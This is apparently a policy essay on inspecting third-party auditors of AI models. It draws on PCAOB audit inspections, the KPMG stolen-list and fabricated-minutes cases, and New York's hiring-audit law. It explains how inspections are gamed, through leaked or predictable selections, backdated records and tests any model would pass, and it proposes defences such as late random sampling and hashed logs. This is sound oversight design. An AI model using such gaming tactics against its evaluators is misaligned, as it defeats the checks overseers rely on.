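Inspectors usually arrive after an audit is over, so they judge it mainly from the auditors' files. An auditor who filled in every form without much thought may therefore do better in an inspection than one who thought hard about a doubtful figure but wrote little down.

*PCAOB Inspections*, a study based on 55 surveys and 20 interviews of auditors between 2012 and 2017, compares an inspection to a trial in which the inspector is prosecutor, judge and jury. According to a passage quoted in Going Concern's *The Truth About Public Accounting, Part III*, the auditors thought their work had improved overall, but some partners worried that they were becoming experts in documentation and losing their accounting skills. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board’s credibility problem* reports that a former Yahoo finance chief asked the PCAOB to better distinguish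 genuine errors from "paperwork issues".

An AI auditor could easily keep perfect records of 50 tests that any model would pass. An inspector who checks only that each test has a plan, a log and a signature would approve the audit. To find the problem, the inspector would have to ask whether an unsafe model could have failed the tests.

Even an imperfect inspector helps an honest auditor, who can tell a demanding client that someone will later ask to see the evidence. Inspectors can also compare auditors, which a customer who sees one report at a time can't do.

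### How the PCAOB inspects

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It chooses most audits to review because they look risky. It reviewed 64 Deloitte audits in 2025, picking 48 for risk and 12 at random, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). A special team chose the other four to look at particular topics, such as work that Deloitte had sent to offshore centers. Inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the most complex or error-prone areas.

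A Part I.A deficiency, the most serious kind of finding, means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
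| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

An audit can be deficient even if the company's accounts are correct. In one of Deloitte's three deficient audits, the firm hadn't tested any controls over the prices that a consumer-goods company used to record revenue in some of its business units. The revenue figures could still have been right, and the PCAOB didn't classify any of the three opinions as incorrect. The PCAOB often can't tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, because it has only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, and no direct access to the company's books or managers.

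An AI auditor who approves a model after 20 prompts has likewise given an unsupported opinion, even if the model is safe. An AI inspector could go further than the PCAOB and rerun some of the tests, to check whether the results were right as well as whether the auditor's file was complete. The inspector would need access to the model, so the right to inspect has to cover the developer as well as the auditor.

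Finding no deficiencies proves even less. Inspectors found deficiencies in three of the 48 Deloitte audits they chose for risk and in none of the 12 they chose at random. But even if 22% of all the firm's audits had been deficient, a random sample of 12 would have included none of them about 5% of the time.

### Better audits or an easier inspector

The combined rate for the Big Four audit firms fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that this was random variation at 1 in 14,000. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, also replaced all but one of the inspector's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff.

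The post also points to odd dates on the four firms' reports. A year earlier, all four had the same date. This time, Deloitte's and KPMG's are dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. One possible explanation is that firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed. The post calls this speculation, since the law keeps such challenges secret.

A third explanation is that the inspectors looked at different things. The PCAOB cautions that its results aren't necessarily comparable from year to year, because the mix of audits changes. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Audits may have become worse and then better, but a changing standard would produce the same numbers.

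Somebody with access to the files could separate these explanations by taking a random sample of audits from both years, removing the dates, and having experienced inspectors regrade them. An AI inspector could plan for this from the start by regrading a few old audits every year.

### Do inspections improve audits?

Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher, studied the PCAOB's confidential data from 2003 to 2013 while working there. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) describes the results. After inspectors found a serious deficiency, the audit firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year, compared with clients whose audits the PCAOB hadn't inspected. Partners, the most senior staff, spent 20% more. Two years later, fewer of these clients had to correct their published accounts. Auditors also worked harder on other clients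 when the same office or partner had received a finding.

But when an audit passed, its quality fell the next year, and the hours spent on it fell the year after that. Part of this pattern would appear even if inspections had no effect, because an unusually bad or good audit tends to be followed by a more typical one. That doesn't easily explain why partners put in a fifth more time. Aobdia suggests that auditors relax because a pass makes another inspection of the same client less likely, and recommends more random inspections.

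Other researchers compared auditors who came under inspection with those who didn't. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls and to warn that a client might fail. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to a given amount of earnings news once the PCAOB had begun inspecting a company's auditor. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, though not necessarily that the figures were more accurate.

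Effort also depends on whether auditors can guess what inspectors will choose. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, studied the often predictable inspections that large audit firms run on their own staff. Audit teams worked harder on the audits that inspectors later selected, and the extra effort made a good rating more likely. After a good rating, they went back to their earlier level of effort.

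The PCAOB's choices are partly predictable too. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* used records of which company filings the PCAOB had looked up, and a list of inspected KPMG audits, to model which audits it picks. Using only public information, the model came close to predicting which Big Four audits the PCAOB would inspect. According to George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB’s curtain* (2025), the PCAOB inspects the audits of very large companies almost every year, and a new finance chief or a switch to a smaller auditor also attracts its attention. The predicted inspections were not linked to later corrections of the accounts. So the PCAOB may not have been choosing the audits most likely to fail, though its inspections could also have prevented some failures.

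### KPMG and the stolen list

Between 2015 and 2017, some senior people at KPMG in the United States obtained the PCAOB's confidential list of KPMG audits to inspect. Former PCAOB staff who had joined the firm helped them, as did a PCAOB employee who wanted a job there. According to The Accountant, KPMG staff reviewed the chosen audits again, kept the reason within a "circle of trust" and gave other partners a false explanation. In January 2017, after missing out on a promotion, the PCAOB employee also passed on that year's list, along with a CV.

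The scheme came out when a partner learned that one of her audits was on the list and reported it. KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that it had altered past audit work after receiving the stolen information and that its staff had cheated on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

The criminal cases against the people involved later collapsed because, according to Law360's *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*, prosecutors concluded they hadn't shown that the list was "property" under the fraud laws. A legislature that sets up an AI inspector should therefore make it a specific offense to leak or use the inspector's plans.

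An inspection can be worthless if the list of audits to be inspected leaks to the firm. Suppose 30 of a firm's 100 audits are poor and inspectors choose 10 at random. On average, they will find three poor ones. If the firm sees the list and fixes the poor audits on it in time, the inspectors will find none, although about 27 poor audits remain.

When inspectors and auditors move between the same few employers, it is hard to keep secret what will be inspected. The selection is less likely to leak if nobody makes it until the last moment. As in a backcheck, an AI inspector could wait until the auditors had handed over their final records before drawing the random sample.

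### KPMG and the Carillion audit

Carillion, a British construction and services company, collapsed in January 2018. KPMG had approved its accounts for 2016, and inspectors from the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, had reviewed that audit. In 2022 a tribunal found that KPMG staff had given the inspectors false and misleading documents, including meeting minutes that staff wrote after the inspection began and passed off as records from the time of the audit. The tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million for this and similar conduct involving another client. The fine would have been £20 million if KPMG hadn't reported the matter itself and cooperated.

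This fine was for misleading the inspectors. In 2023, the Council fined KPMG another £21 million for failures in the Carillion audits themselves.

A surprise inspection wouldn't have solved this problem, because the staff made up the records after they knew what the inspectors wanted. The inspectors needed the original files. An AI auditor could send the inspector a copy of its logs as the tests run, or publish a hash of them each day, as with a pre-registered plan. The inspector should also take transcripts directly from the testing system rather than ask the auditor to assemble a file. These steps don't prove that a log was accurate to begin with, but they stop people from writing missing records a year later.

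Both deceptions were discovered because people inside KPMG reported them. An inspector should therefore give an audit firm's staff a confidential way to report misconduct, and the law should protect those who use it.

### An AI audit law in practice

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, employers can't use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

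The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 18% of women, for example, the impact ratio for women is 0.60. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks another law against discrimination.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Someone looking at a website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or has ignored the law. An employer with embarrassing results also has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

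The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt add that the department did little proactive enforcement and agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

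A law on advanced AI could avoid part of this problem by requiring every developer above a certain size to publish either an audit or a signed statement of why it doesn't need one. A missing document would then be a clear violation.

### What current rules ask of outside evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest of the main rules now in force. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Few evaluators are available, so the second exception could apply often. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been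 able to fine developers of general-purpose AI for violating the Act since August 2026.

Under the code, evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing and protect confidential information. But no official body certifies them, so the developer is the first to judge who is qualified.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require outside evaluation. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none could comply by saying so. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

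New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law and also doesn't require an outside audit. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, and that office could eventually develop the expertise to check evaluators' work. Illinois will require yearly audits, but only from 2028.

### Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors"

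Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions to fill this gap. One is an accreditation program with tiers and with separate endorsements for different specialties, since a team that is good at testing hacking skills may know nothing about biological viruses. The other is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could discipline auditors, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good audits are and to publish the results.

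Accreditation is easier to set up than inspection of finished audits, but it mostly shows what auditors can do, not what they did for a particular client. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified and still filed false reports. If there is money for only one, inspection is probably the better choice.

Inspecting auditors would cost little compared with what the few developers of the most advanced models spend on a single model, though cost is a common objection. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If six companies each had two audits of that size a year and inspectors repeated a tenth of the work, the repeats would take about 34 person-weeks, less than one full-time job. Management, legal work and secure facilities would add a good deal to this, but the total would still be small by that comparison. Audits themselves may also become more expensive. *Do PCAOB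 Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that audit fees rose when inspectors reported more deficiencies, presumably because auditors did more work.

Finding inspectors is harder, because the best candidates already work for developers or auditors and might want to return there. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The stolen list suggests that inspectors need them too, but such rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Because the industry is small, an inspector could look at every major audit each year. Auditors would then know that an inspection was coming, but not which tests the inspector would repeat.

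Capture by industry is the most serious objection, because a weak inspector could be worse than none if it made people trust bad audits. The industry can influence the inspector indirectly by lobbying whoever appoints its board and sets its budget, and the PCAOB's recent history shows how quickly a government can change both. A law could make this harder by fixing the budget for several years and staggering the board's terms. It could also require the inspector to publish how many findings it dropped between the draft and final reports, and why. That number would have helped readers of the 2025 results decide whether audits had improved.

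The White House accord doesn't provide for inspecting the auditors that companies are now hiring. Until someone inspects them, a regulator or large customer can ask for an audit contract that requires the auditor to keep its original logs for several years and let an outside team recheck its work.
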